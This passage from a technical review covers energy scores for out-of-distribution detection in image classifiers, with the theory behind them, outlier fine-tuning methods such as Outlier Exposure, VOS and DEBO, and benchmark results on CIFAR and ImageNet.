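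For example, if three logits start at 0 and can move freely, one step of size 1 changes them to 0.67, -0.33 and -0.33, and the energy falls from -1.10 to -1.22. But the argument covers only training images. The same weights produce the logits of every other image, and nothing in the loss prevents a step from lowering the energy of outliers as much or more.

### Adding the same amount to every logit

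A more basic problem is that the loss does not constrain the energy. Adding any function g(x) to all the logits of each image lowers the energy by g(x) but changes neither the class probabilities nor the loss, because softmax cancels any shift shared by all the logits.

Grathwohl and colleagues controlled this level in JEM by adding a density term to the loss. An ordinary classifier's loss has no such term. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (Burapacheep and Li, 2024) states as a theorem that a classifier's energy need not reflect the density of its inputs, even when its class probabilities are correct.

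If g(x) = E(x), for example, every input has an energy of 0 and the detector's AUROC is 0.5. If g(x) = 2E(x), the energy becomes -E(x) and the ranking reverses. The AUROC of Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier on SVHN would then fall from 0.91 to 0.09, while its predictions, confidences and loss would stay the same.

In real networks, the training procedure limits g. The last layer computes each logit as fₖ = wₖ·z + bₖ, where z is the image's feature vector and wₖ holds the weights for class k. The gradients given above add up to zero over the classes, so a plain training step leaves the sum of the wₖ unchanged. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, pulls that sum towards zero. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, report that in their networks, which started from small weights, the weights for each feature added up to almost exactly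 zero across the classes.

In such a network, the average logit f̄ is nearly the same for every input. Since log p(k|x) = fₖ(x) + E(x) for each class, averaging over the K classes gives

E(x) = (1/K) Σₖ log p(k|x) - f̄(x).

If the average logit f̄ is the same for every input, energy ranks inputs by their average log-probability over the classes, which can be calculated from the softmax output alone. This weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that softmax discards something useful. The maximum softmax probability still discards information, because it does not reflect how improbable each of the other classes is, but the full set of probabilities would contain all the information in the energy. Liang and colleagues observed that in-distribution images and outliers often have similar average logits, which suggests that f̄ is close to constant for many classifiers.

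### When the energy is a density

Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, worked out conditions under which an energy score does rank inputs by density. They assume that each class follows a Gaussian with its own mean μₖ, that all classes share a covariance Σ, and that all are equally common. The best possible classifier can then use either of two sets of logits:

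fₖ(x) = -½(x - μₖ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x - μₖ), or fₖ(x) = μₖᵀΣ⁻¹x - ½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ.

The quadratic and linear logits differ by ½xᵀΣ⁻¹x, which is the same for every class, so they give identical class probabilities. The energy equals -log p(x) plus a constant when it is computed from the quadratic logits, but not when it is computed from the linear ones, which a single network layer would produce.

Morteza and Li illustrate the problem in one dimension, with two classes centred at 2 and -2, each with variance 1. The linear logits are 2x - 2 and -2x - 2. The energies below follow from the two formulas.

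| x | Top-class probability | Energy, linear logits | Energy, quadratic logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | -2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | -6.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | -18.00 | 32.00 |

Both energies are higher at 0, between the classes, than at 2, the centre of one class. Beyond the class centres, the energy from the linear logits falls while the other rises. An input at 10 is eight standard deviations from the nearest centre, but the linear logits give it a much lower energy than almost any training example.

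Their own score, GEM, applies the quadratic form to the features of a trained classifier. GEM is the Gaussian mixture that Lafon and colleagues later corrected with a neural network. If the features meet the assumptions, thresholding GEM is the same as thresholding the true density of the features. When the classes are not equally common, this still holds if they are weighted by frequency.

Even when that guarantee holds, energy has the same weaknesses as density. Morteza and Li show that the average of exp(-E) over outliers tends to zero as the outliers move away from all the classes, but that detection gets harder with more classes. Suppose the class centres lie at distance 2 from the origin in perpendicular directions, and the outliers are centred on the origin with the same unit variance as the classes. With two classes, their formula gives an average exp(-E) of 1.14 for in-distribution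 inputs and 0.74 for outliers, up to a common factor. With ten classes, the averages are 2.22 for in-distribution inputs and 3.68 for outliers, so on this measure the outliers look more typical than the in-distribution inputs. This happens because an outlier near the origin is fairly close to every class, so each new class adds to its score.

In tests with Liu and colleagues' networks and outliers, GEM lowered the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 from 73.6% to 57.0%. On CIFAR-10, GEM raised the average FPR95 from 33.0% to 37.2%, although the AUROC improved from 0.919 to 0.932. A score with a proof is therefore not always the better detector, since real features only roughly satisfy the proof's assumptions.

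### Fixed-length features

Burapacheep and Li removed most of the freedom in the logits by changing the network. Their method, Intrinsic Likelihood (INK), scales every feature vector z to length one and represents each class k by a unit vector μₖ. The logit is μₖ·z/τ, where τ is a temperature. They model each class's features with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the Gaussian on the surface of a sphere, whose density is proportional to exp(μₖ·z/τ). The proportionality constant is the same for all classes and inputs, so if the classes are equally common, the log of the summed exponentials of the logits is log p(z) plus a constant.

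This derivation is valid, but it assumes a particular distribution for the features. The network is still trained with a classification loss, which favors correct class probabilities but does not measure whether each class's features follow that distribution. Like any density over features, the resulting density also cannot reflect information about the input that the network has discarded.

Burapacheep and Li tested INK on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. The table shows the average AUROC across three far-OOD sets and the AUROC on NINCO, a near-OOD set of new classes. CIDER trains fixed-length features with a similar loss but scores an input by its distance to nearby training examples.

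| Score | ResNet-50, far-OOD | ResNet-50, NINCO | Transformer, far-OOD | Transformer, NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.853 | 0.800 | 0.860 | 0.781 |
| Energy | 0.899 | 0.797 | 0.787 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.616 | 0.624 | 0.926 | 0.865 |
| CIDER | 0.920 | 0.824 | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| INK | 0.968 | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.846 |

INK beats ordinary energy in all four columns. Part of that gain must come from the different training, because CIDER also beats energy in all four, and its score is not presented as a measure of likelihood. On the transformer, CIDER is slightly ahead of INK. On CIFAR-100, INK raised the far-OOD average from 0.772 to 0.853 but left the near-OOD average unchanged at 0.79.

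The transformer's ordinary energy score is clearly worse than its softmax confidence at detecting both kinds of outlier, which would be surprising if energy reliably tracked density.

### Energy and the largest logit

If density does not explain the score, the formula itself offers a simpler description. The sum of exponentials is at least as large as its largest term and at most K times that term, so

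f_max(x) ≤ -E(x) ≤ f_max(x) + log K.

The negative energy, -E(x), exceeds the largest logit by exactly -log p_max, where p_max is the maximum softmax probability. This gap is 0.01 when p_max is 0.99 and 0.69 when p_max is 0.5. It reaches its upper limit, log K, only when the logits for all K classes are equal. That limit is 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000.

When the network classifies an image confidently, the energy is within a few hundredths of the negative of the largest logit. The other logits matter mainly for uncertain images, and they matter more when there are many classes. Any constant advantage in a class's logits also affects the energy, so *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) first subtracts each class's average logit.

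The same bound applies to GEM, whose largest term is the Mahalanobis score for the nearest class. In Morteza and Li's experiments, replacing the sum with its largest term changed the FPR95 from 57.03% to 57.01% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.21% to 36.96% on CIFAR-10. So to explain the energy score, we mostly need to explain why the largest logit tends to be smaller for outliers.

### The familiarity hypothesis

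Dietterich and Guyer propose the familiarity hypothesis, that outliers produce smaller logits because they lack features the network has learned, not because the network detects anything new in them. A logit is a weighted sum of feature activations. If a network has learned features for wheels and windscreens, a photograph of a bottle activates neither, so the logits for cars and buses lack the contributions that usually make them large.

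A count of active features fits this account. In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, images from those classes activated about ten features above a threshold of 1, while images from the other four classes activated about six features.

To check that the missing activations came from the objects and not the backgrounds, Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They trained a network on eight classes and held out seven to serve as new classes. They then blurred only the object in each photograph of a known class and recorded how much each feature changed. The changes showed which features respond to an object's presence and which respond to its absence.

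For each of 857 photographs of new classes, one study compared every feature's contribution to the top logit with its usual contribution for known objects. In the photograph with the lowest top logit, object-related features together contributed 7.53 less than usual. Features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for 6.23 of this drop. Across all the photographs, this group of features produced nearly all the variation in the score.

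This is good evidence about where the signal comes from, but the signal was weak, with an AUROC of 0.67. In the photographs the detector scored as most normal, the new objects activated the known features more strongly than usual.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions:

- **Relevant features should matter most.** The largest logit uses only features relevant to a class, while the Mahalanobis distance uses all of them. On five splits into known and new classes, the largest logit had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.88, and the Mahalanobis distance between 0.45 and 0.63.
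- **Hiding a known object should make it look new.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC on PASCAL VOC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.
- **Training on more classes should help.** With ten known and ten new classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

The occlusion result supports the hypothesis most directly. The poor Mahalanobis scores do not generalise, as the transformer results in the table above show. The extra classes may have helped by providing better features, which is the hypothesis's explanation, but training on them also taught the network to lower the ten known logits on images of other things. That could improve detection even if the features stayed the same.

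The hypothesis predicts that some unfamiliar inputs will get low energy and so be missed. One is a photograph containing both a dog and an unknown object, because the dog activates all the usual features. Another is a new class built from familiar parts. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls this second case the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confidently mistake new categories for very similar known ones. A density estimate could in principle flag an unusual combination of familiar features, but a sum of the features' contributions may not.

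### The length of the feature vector

Fewer and weaker activations make the feature vector z shorter, which affects energy more than confidence. If we ignore the constants bₖ, halving z halves every logit. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 become 5, 1 and 0.5, so the energy rises from -10.0 to -5.0 while the confidence falls only from 0.9995 to 0.97.

Known images have long feature vectors because, once the network classifies a training image correctly, making its features larger still lowers the loss by widening the gaps between the logits. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) bases its detector on the difference in feature length between known and unfamiliar images. *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) describes a related pattern, in which the features of outliers gather near a single point, and uses the distance from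 that point as its score.

Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that images of a single colour often produce small activations and therefore short feature vectors, so a classifier's energy should be high for them. Flows and early trained energy models, however, gave simple images low energy. An image with little detail is easy to model but gives a classifier little to recognise, so the two kinds of energy can fail on different outliers.

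Outliers do not always have shorter feature vectors, however. Müller and Hein studied 44 ImageNet models and report that in some of them, outliers from NINCO have longer feature vectors than ImageNet images do. They attribute the earlier findings of shorter outlier features largely to simple networks trained for a very long time. A developer should therefore measure feature lengths in a new network rather than assume that outliers will have shorter ones. Differences in length can also impair other detectors. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) confirms that longer features go with larger logits, yet its flows detected far-OOD images much better after the features had been scaled to equal length.

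### Far from the training data

Some inputs activate familiar features far more strongly than any training example. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analysed how these networks behave as an input grows in magnitude.

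A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear, up to a constant, within each. Multiply an input x by an increasing number α, and the result eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, every logit follows a straight line:

fₖ(αx) = αsₖ + aₖ.

Hein and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, the confidence in one class approaches 1 along almost every such ray, because the gap between the logit with the largest slope sₖ and the other logits keeps growing.

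Their theorem concerns confidence, but the bound on the largest logit extends the argument to energy. If the largest slope is positive, the largest logit grows without limit, so the energy falls without limit. If all the slopes are negative, the energy rises as it should while the confidence still approaches 1, so energy can detect inputs that confidence misses. Ordinary training makes this second case unlikely. When the weights sum to zero over the classes, the slopes do too, so at least one slope is positive unless all are zero.

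In the two-class example with linear logits, the energy is almost exactly 2 - 2x for x well above zero, so it is -18 at x = 10 and -198 at x = 100. A detector that flags energies above 1 accepts about 95% of the training data, but it also accepts every input beyond the class centres, however distant. A threshold low enough to reject the input at x = 10 would also reject practically all the training data.

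Hein and colleagues note that pixel values have fixed limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It matters more for sensor readings and other measurements without a natural maximum. Elflein and colleagues saw the predicted behaviour in joint energy models, and their constraint that output weights be negative prevents it by ruling out positive slopes. Other designs avoid it too. GEM's energy rises with the square of the distance in feature space, and INK's logits cannot exceed 1/τ. In a radial basis function network, which compares an input with stored examples, all the logits tend to zero far from those examples. The energy then approaches -log K, which is higher than the energy of any input whose largest logit exceeds log K.

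### Outliers altered to lower their energy

Dietterich and Guyer predicted that someone could easily hide a new object by altering its image to raise a single logit. One is enough because, by the bound, a large logit for any class guarantees a low energy, whatever the other logits are.

Detectors can fail on deliberately altered images. Gursoy and Mansard recently tested 15 detectors on four ImageNet networks, using in-distribution images altered to mislead the classifier but not the detectors themselves. Several strong detectors did little better than guessing on at least one network, though not all on the same one.

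Attacks that target the detector do more damage. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) altered outliers to make them look normal to the detector. The table gives the energy score's AUROC, averaged over several outlier sets, for three limits on how much each image could change.

| Training data | Smallest change | Medium change | Largest change |
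|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.552 | 0.229 | 0.032 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.474 | 0.227 | 0.052 |

OpenOOD v1.5 reports AUROCs of about 0.88 to 0.91 for energy on CIFAR-10 with unaltered images. Even the smallest alteration lowered energy's AUROC to near chance, and the largest gave almost every outlier a lower energy than the in-distribution images. Maximum softmax probability has the same weakness, with its AUROC on CIFAR-10 falling to 0.578, 0.251 and 0.038.

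Stoica and colleagues made the score more robust by taking the median energy over 25 noisy copies of each image and rewarding images whose energy stayed stable. On CIFAR-10 this raised the three AUROCs to 0.806, 0.700 and 0.512, but at the largest change the detector was still little better than guessing.

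## Training a classifier to give outliers high energy

The usual classification loss doesn't control the overall level of a classifier's logits, so ordinary training raises the energy of outliers only as a side effect. A developer who has example outliers can train the classifier directly to give outliers high energy. Liu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning their classifiers with auxiliary outliers from a different source than the test outliers.

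### One penalty for each source

For a training image x with label y and an auxiliary outlier u, the loss is

-log p(y|x) + λ [ max(0, E(x) - m_in)² + max(0, m_out - E(u))² ].

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second penalises a training image whose energy is above m_in, and the third penalises an outlier whose energy is below m_out. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

For CIFAR-10, they used m_in = -23 and m_out = -5. The CIFAR-10 photograph in their earlier example had an energy of -11.19, so its penalty would be (-11.19 + 23)² ≈ 139. The house number in that example had an energy of -7.11, and an auxiliary outlier with the same energy would have a penalty of (-5 + 7.11)² ≈ 4.5. An outlier with an energy of -3 would have no penalty because its energy is above m_out.

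The paper's main text swaps the candidate margins, listing -3, -5 and -7 for m_in and values from -15 to -27 for m_out. If m_in were -5 and m_out were -23, neither of these two images would incur a penalty, even before fine-tuning. The appendix gives the correct values, with m_in at -23 for CIFAR-10 and -27 for CIFAR-100, and m_out at -5 for both.

Liu and colleagues also tried a single penalty on the difference between the two energies. This could stabilize the difference but not the energies themselves, so they kept two margins. Fine-tuning for ten epochs took about six minutes on one GPU.

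### Comparison with Outlier Exposure

The main competing method was Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2019). It also uses auxiliary outliers, but trains the classifier to assign every class the same probability on them. The loss for an outlier u is -(1/K) Σₖ log p(k|u), where K is the number of classes, and the detector then uses the maximum softmax probability as its score.

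The two methods constrain different properties of the logits. Logits of (0, 0, 0) and (20, 20, 20) both satisfy Outlier Exposure perfectly, although their energies are -1.1 and -21.1. Logits of (4, -20, -20) satisfy the energy margin with an energy of -4, although the classifier is almost certain of the first class.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks both ways, with the same auxiliary images, learning rate and batch size. The table gives the FPR95 in percent.

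| Outliers | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 12.94 | 5.34 | 61.11 | 57.01 |
| SVHN | 4.36 | 1.04 | 65.91 | 28.97 |
| Places365 | 19.07 | 9.00 | 57.92 | 51.23 |
| LSUN, cropped | 2.89 | 1.67 | 21.92 | 16.04 |
| LSUN, resized | 5.59 | 1.25 | 69.36 | 64.83 |
| iSUN | 6.32 | 1.60 | 72.39 | 67.23 |
| Average | 8.53 | 3.32 | 58.10 | 47.55 |

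Without fine-tuning, the average FPR95 of the energy score was 33.01% on CIFAR-10 and 73.60% on CIFAR-100, so both methods lower it considerably. Energy fine-tuning has the lower FPR95 in every row. On CIFAR-100, its average advantage falls from 10.6 to 5.3 percentage points when SVHN is excluded.

The fine-tuned CIFAR-100 classifier still accepts about two thirds of the resized LSUN and iSUN images. Before fine-tuning, the classifier accepted only 21% of the LSUN images and 26% of the iSUN images when scored with the Mahalanobis distance, and it also did better on Textures. A different score can therefore help more than training on outliers.

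Fine-tuning changed the classification error only slightly in these experiments, from 5.16% to 4.87% on CIFAR-10 (the paper's text gives 4.98%) and from 24.04% to 24.58% on CIFAR-100. Each result comes from one fine-tuning run with a fixed seed.

The loss of accuracy can be larger. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 classifier on other auxiliary images, and its accuracy fell from 77.16% to 73.47%. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2024) reports that the accuracy of classifiers trained for outlier detection often collapses when the images contain slight noise, so accuracy on clean images can also be misleading.

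### The choice of auxiliary images

Liu and colleagues took their auxiliary outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the same web-scraped collection that DAT used. Its creators later withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu showed that it contained offensive images.

Both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of Tiny Images, the collection that supplies the auxiliary images. Liu and colleagues removed every image that appears in either dataset, but the remaining images have the same origin and format. The auxiliary images are therefore unusually similar to the test outliers when a CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on CIFAR-100. Fine-tuning raised the AUROC on this pair from 0.87 to 0.94. The scene datasets and Textures have separate origins, but such a broad collection probably includes similar pictures.

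Bitterwolf and colleagues measured how much this matters by using OpenImages, another large collection of photographs, as the auxiliary set. The table gives the FPR95 (%) for CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Outliers | Softmax, no auxiliary images | Outlier Exposure, Tiny Images | Outlier Exposure, OpenImages | Energy, Tiny Images | Energy, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 47.87 | 1.96 | 9.58 | 1.58 | 10.39 |
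| CelebA | 76.00 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 1.19 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.43 | 26.12 | 54.05 | 30.03 | 65.60 |

With either auxiliary set, both methods detect almost all the faces and most of the house numbers. On CIFAR-100, most of the benefit disappears with OpenImages, and the energy score does worse than the softmax confidence of a classifier trained without outliers. The networks trained with OpenImages also used stronger data augmentation, but the auxiliary set is the most likely reason for such a large change.

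Differences in preprocessing can also make an auxiliary set ineffective. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if the auxiliary images were resized with a different interpolation method from the in-distribution training images, the network learned to recognise the resizing. It separated the two sets of images perfectly but failed to generalise to the test outliers.

Energy fine-tuning had no consistent advantage over Outlier Exposure in these tests. With Tiny Images, the average FPR95 over seven sets of outliers for CIFAR-10 was 9.0% for energy and 8.3% for Outlier Exposure. Over six sets for CIFAR-100, it was 33.0% for energy and 34.9% for Outlier Exposure. The test outliers differed from those of Liu and colleagues and included two kinds of artificial noise, so these results don't contradict theirs, but they show that the ranking depends on the test.

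### What the fine-tuned energy estimates

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out which energy would minimise the loss if the network could represent any function and had unlimited data. Suppose the training data and the auxiliary set supply equally many images, and let p be the probability that an input x came from the training data. For an energy E between the margins, the expected penalty is

p (E - m_in)² + (1 - p)(m_out - E)².

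Setting the derivative to zero gives

E(x) = p m_in + (1 - p) m_out.

If r is the density of x in the training data divided by its density in the auxiliary set, then p = r/(1 + r). With the CIFAR-10 margins, an input should have an energy of -21.2 if it is nine times as common in the training data as in the auxiliary set, -14 if it is equally common in both, and -6.8 if it is nine times as common in the auxiliary set.

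Ranking inputs by this energy is therefore the same as ranking them by the ratio r, and the margins affect only the scale. The cross-entropy term doesn't interfere, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it.

Fine-tuning gives the energy a statistical meaning that an ordinary classifier's energy lacks. Unlike plain density, the ratio of in-distribution density to outlier density doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. A simple image's high density also doesn't raise this ratio if the density is equally high in both sources.

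In the same analysis, plain density is the special case in which the auxiliary set is uniform noise. The density of uniform noise is constant, so dividing by it doesn't change how inputs are ranked. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 images from uniform noise. It detected noise perfectly, but its AUROC was only 0.47 on CIFAR-100 and 0.35 on CelebA. Noise is so easy to recognise that the network could detect it without learning anything about photographs.

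Outlier Exposure has a slightly different ideal solution. Its best probability for class k is p × p(k|x) + (1 - p)/K, where p(k|x) is the correct class probability for in-distribution inputs, so its score is

p × [max p(k|x) - 1/K] + 1/K.

This combines the density ratio with ordinary classification confidence, but when all classes are equally likely, the bracket is zero and the ratio has no effect. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin has a national design, and the other is the same in every country. For a photograph of the common side, the classifier should give every country equal probability. If the auxiliary outliers are poker chips, Outlier Exposure trains the network to give them the same equal probabilities, so its score cannot separate coins from chips. An energy or a separate output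 for outliers could separate them.

### When the test outliers are different

The ratio is informative only where the training data or the auxiliary set has examples. The energy of an input unlike anything in either set depends on how the network generalises, because the loss does not determine it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an extreme case in which SVHN was the only auxiliary set for CIFAR-10. They trained a network with class logits and one extra output, a discriminator that estimates p. All values in the table are AUROCs, and the last column is for the score obtained by multiplying this estimate by the classifier's confidence.

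| Outliers | Ordinary classifier, softmax | Discriminator | Discriminator × confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.919 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | 0.794 | 0.651 | 0.821 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.552 | 0.885 |
| Uniform noise | 0.877 | 0.386 | 0.997 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.916 | 0.373 | 0.897 |

The discriminator learned to recognise house numbers and little else. It scored most classroom images as more normal than CIFAR-10 images, although the ordinary classifier detected the classrooms well. Energy fine-tuning carries the same risk because it is trained towards the same ratio. The researchers did not test fine-tuning with SVHN. It may fail less badly than the discriminator because it starts from a trained classifier and lasts only ten epochs.

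Multiplying by the confidence recovered most of the lost performance. Unlike Outlier Exposure's score, this product can also separate the coins from the chips, because it is about 1/K for the common side of a coin and close to 0 for a chip. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend it as the safest choice when a developer doesn't know what the outliers will look like.

### Virtual outliers in feature space

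A developer without a suitable collection of outliers can make them from the training data. Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), which Xuefeng Du, Zhaoning Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, creates outliers as features instead of pixels. Like GEM, it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. It then draws many samples from each Gaussian and keeps those with the lowest density, which lie at the edge of the class. The last layer computes the energy of these samples, and an extra loss trains the network to distinguish them from real features by their energy.

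VOS has only a small benefit over the ordinary energy score in the benchmark results of *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024). Averaged over six sets of outliers, the AUROC was 0.898 with VOS and 0.900 without it on CIFAR-10, and 0.812 with VOS and 0.802 without it on CIFAR-100.

Different feature vectors can also have the same energy. A network with 512 features and ten classes has at least 502 independent directions in feature space along which no logit changes. An outlier whose features differ from a training image's only along those directions gets the same energy as that image. *FEVER-OOD* (2025) identifies this as a weakness of energy scores whenever there are more features than classes.

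### Transformed training images as outliers

Wu and colleagues make outliers by altering the training images. They rotate an image, shuffle its patches, cut out a part, blur it, add noise or reduce it to its edges. They then fine-tune a trained classifier for ten epochs to give the altered images higher energy than the originals.

One version of the method uses the two squared penalties of Liu and colleagues, with margins of -25 and -7. The other compares a training image x directly with an altered image x̃, using the loss

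log(1 + exp(-(E(x̃) - E(x))/β)), with β = 10.

The loss is 0.69 when the two energies are equal, 0.31 when the altered image's energy is 10 higher, and 0.05 when it is 30 higher. The formula printed in the paper lacks a minus sign, so it would push the energies in the wrong direction.

Wu and colleagues prefer this loss because Z cancels in the difference between two energies. Z changes during fine-tuning, so lowering an image's energy does not necessarily raise its density. The loss's ideal solution is E(x) = -β log r(x) plus a constant, where r now compares the training images with the altered ones, so this method also estimates a density ratio and is not maximum likelihood.

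The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-18, averaged over three trained networks.

| Training data | Outliers | Energy, no fine-tuning | Two margins | Energy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.864 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.918 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 | Average of six sets | 0.900 | 0.962 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.774 | 0.752 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.820 | 0.885 | 0.986 |
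| CIFAR-100 | Average of six sets | 0.802 | 0.833 | 0.880 |

These are large gains for a method that needs no outside images, and classification accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. The two losses perform almost identically on CIFAR-10. The second does better on CIFAR-100, but it was also run with a higher learning rate and a larger weight, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the formula.

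Rotation alone produced nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of about 0.96. Noise alone gave an average of 0.880, lower than the original classifier's. Blur alone gave the best result on SVHN, 0.998, perhaps because blurred photographs are smooth, like images of house numbers.

In a smaller experiment, fine-tuning helped much more when the auxiliary outliers resembled the test outliers. The classifier recognised handwritten Japanese characters from KMNIST, and the test outliers were MNIST digits. Before fine-tuning, its energy had an AUROC of 0.896. Fine-tuning with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers raised this only to 0.914, while EMNIST, an extension of MNIST with handwritten letters, raised it to 0.998. Altered KMNIST images raised it to 0.986, nearly as high as EMNIST did.

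Wu and colleagues also prove when an outlier is guaranteed to have higher energy than a training image. If no class's weight vector in the last layer is longer than B, moving a distance d in feature space changes the energy by at most B × d. An outlier at distance d from some altered image therefore has higher energy than a training image if the altered image's energy exceeds the training image's by more than B × d. The guarantee is hardest to obtain for outliers far from every altered image, because the required gap grows with d.

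They suggest that this condition fails for CIFAR-10 outliers on a CIFAR-100 classifier because some altered CIFAR-100 images may resemble CIFAR-10 images. The problem disappeared with larger networks, and fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.794 to 0.895 on a ResNet-34 and from 0.823 to 0.946 on a ResNet-50. These improvements need replication. On the same pair of datasets, none of the methods that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested with real auxiliary images exceeded an AUROC of 0.80, but they used a smaller network.

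### Extra classes for outliers

*Dual Energy-Based Model with Open-World Uncertainty Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen and Ding, 2025) again uses auxiliary outliers, but without energy margins. Its method, DEBO, gives a K-class classifier a second set of K outputs for unfamiliar inputs. One softmax covers both sets, so all 2K probabilities add up to one. Training shifts probability towards the correct class for a training image and towards the second set for an outlier.

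The energy of an image with label y is -log p(y|x). It cannot fall below 0, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so the developer does not have to choose target energies such as -23 and -5. The developer still has to choose other settings, including the weights of two loss terms. On CIFAR-100, changing these weights moved the average AUROC between 0.858 and 0.898.

The number of extra outputs mattered most on CIFAR-100, where the average AUROC was 0.853 with one extra output, 0.898 with K and 0.860 with 2K. On CIFAR-10 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the averages for the three versions were within 0.01 of one another, and the best were 0.967 and 0.881, respectively.

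The next table compares methods on CIFAR-100 by AUROC. The average also includes iSUN and two versions of LSUN.

| Outliers | Energy, no fine-tuning | Outlier Exposure | Energy fine-tuning | DEBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.739 | 0.751 |
| MNIST | 0.756 | 0.858 | 0.897 | 0.969 |
| SVHN | 0.841 | 0.889 | 0.847 | 0.949 |
| Textures | 0.757 | 0.825 | 0.799 | 0.866 |
| Places365 | 0.791 | 0.789 | 0.771 | 0.812 |
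| Average of eight sets | 0.813 | 0.835 | 0.843 | 0.898 |

DEBO has the highest average by a clear margin, and even its weakest setting beats the other methods. But all three methods trained on outliers do worse than the ordinary energy score when the outliers come from CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues' ResNet-18 had the same problem with altered images. Training on outliers mainly helps with far-OOD inputs here and can make new classes that resemble the known ones harder to detect.

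Chen and Ding also found that energy fine-tuning reduced accuracy more than Liu and colleagues had reported. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 72.0%, while DEBO kept it at 77.2%. When they replaced the usual auxiliary outliers with images from a generative model, DEBO's average AUROC was 0.863, compared with 0.838 for Outlier Exposure and 0.837 for energy fine-tuning.

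## Energy scores on ImageNet-scale benchmarks

Most of the classifiers discussed so far sort small images into 10 or 100 classes. ImageNet-1K, the standard large benchmark, has 1,000 classes, many of which look alike, such as breeds of dog. A classifier that recognises a dog but not its breed spreads its probability over several classes, so an in-distribution photograph can get a low maximum softmax probability.

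*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the largest logit as a score that avoids this problem. The paper did not test the energy score, which is close to the negative of the largest logit.

Using softmax or the largest logit made little difference on CIFAR-10, where their average AUROCs were 0.901 and 0.902. The table gives AUROCs for two larger ResNet-50 classifiers, one trained on ImageNet-1K and one on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene. In two-valued noise, every pixel value is either the minimum or the maximum. Blobs are computer-generated shapes, and Places69 contains scene categories that are not in Places365.

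| Training data | Outliers | Softmax | Largest logit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet-1K | Two-valued noise | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-1K | Blobs | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-1K | Textures | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet-1K | LSUN | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ImageNet-1K | Places365 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | Gaussian noise | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
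| Places365 | Two-valued noise | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Places365 | Blobs | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Places365 | Textures | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Places365 | Places69 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

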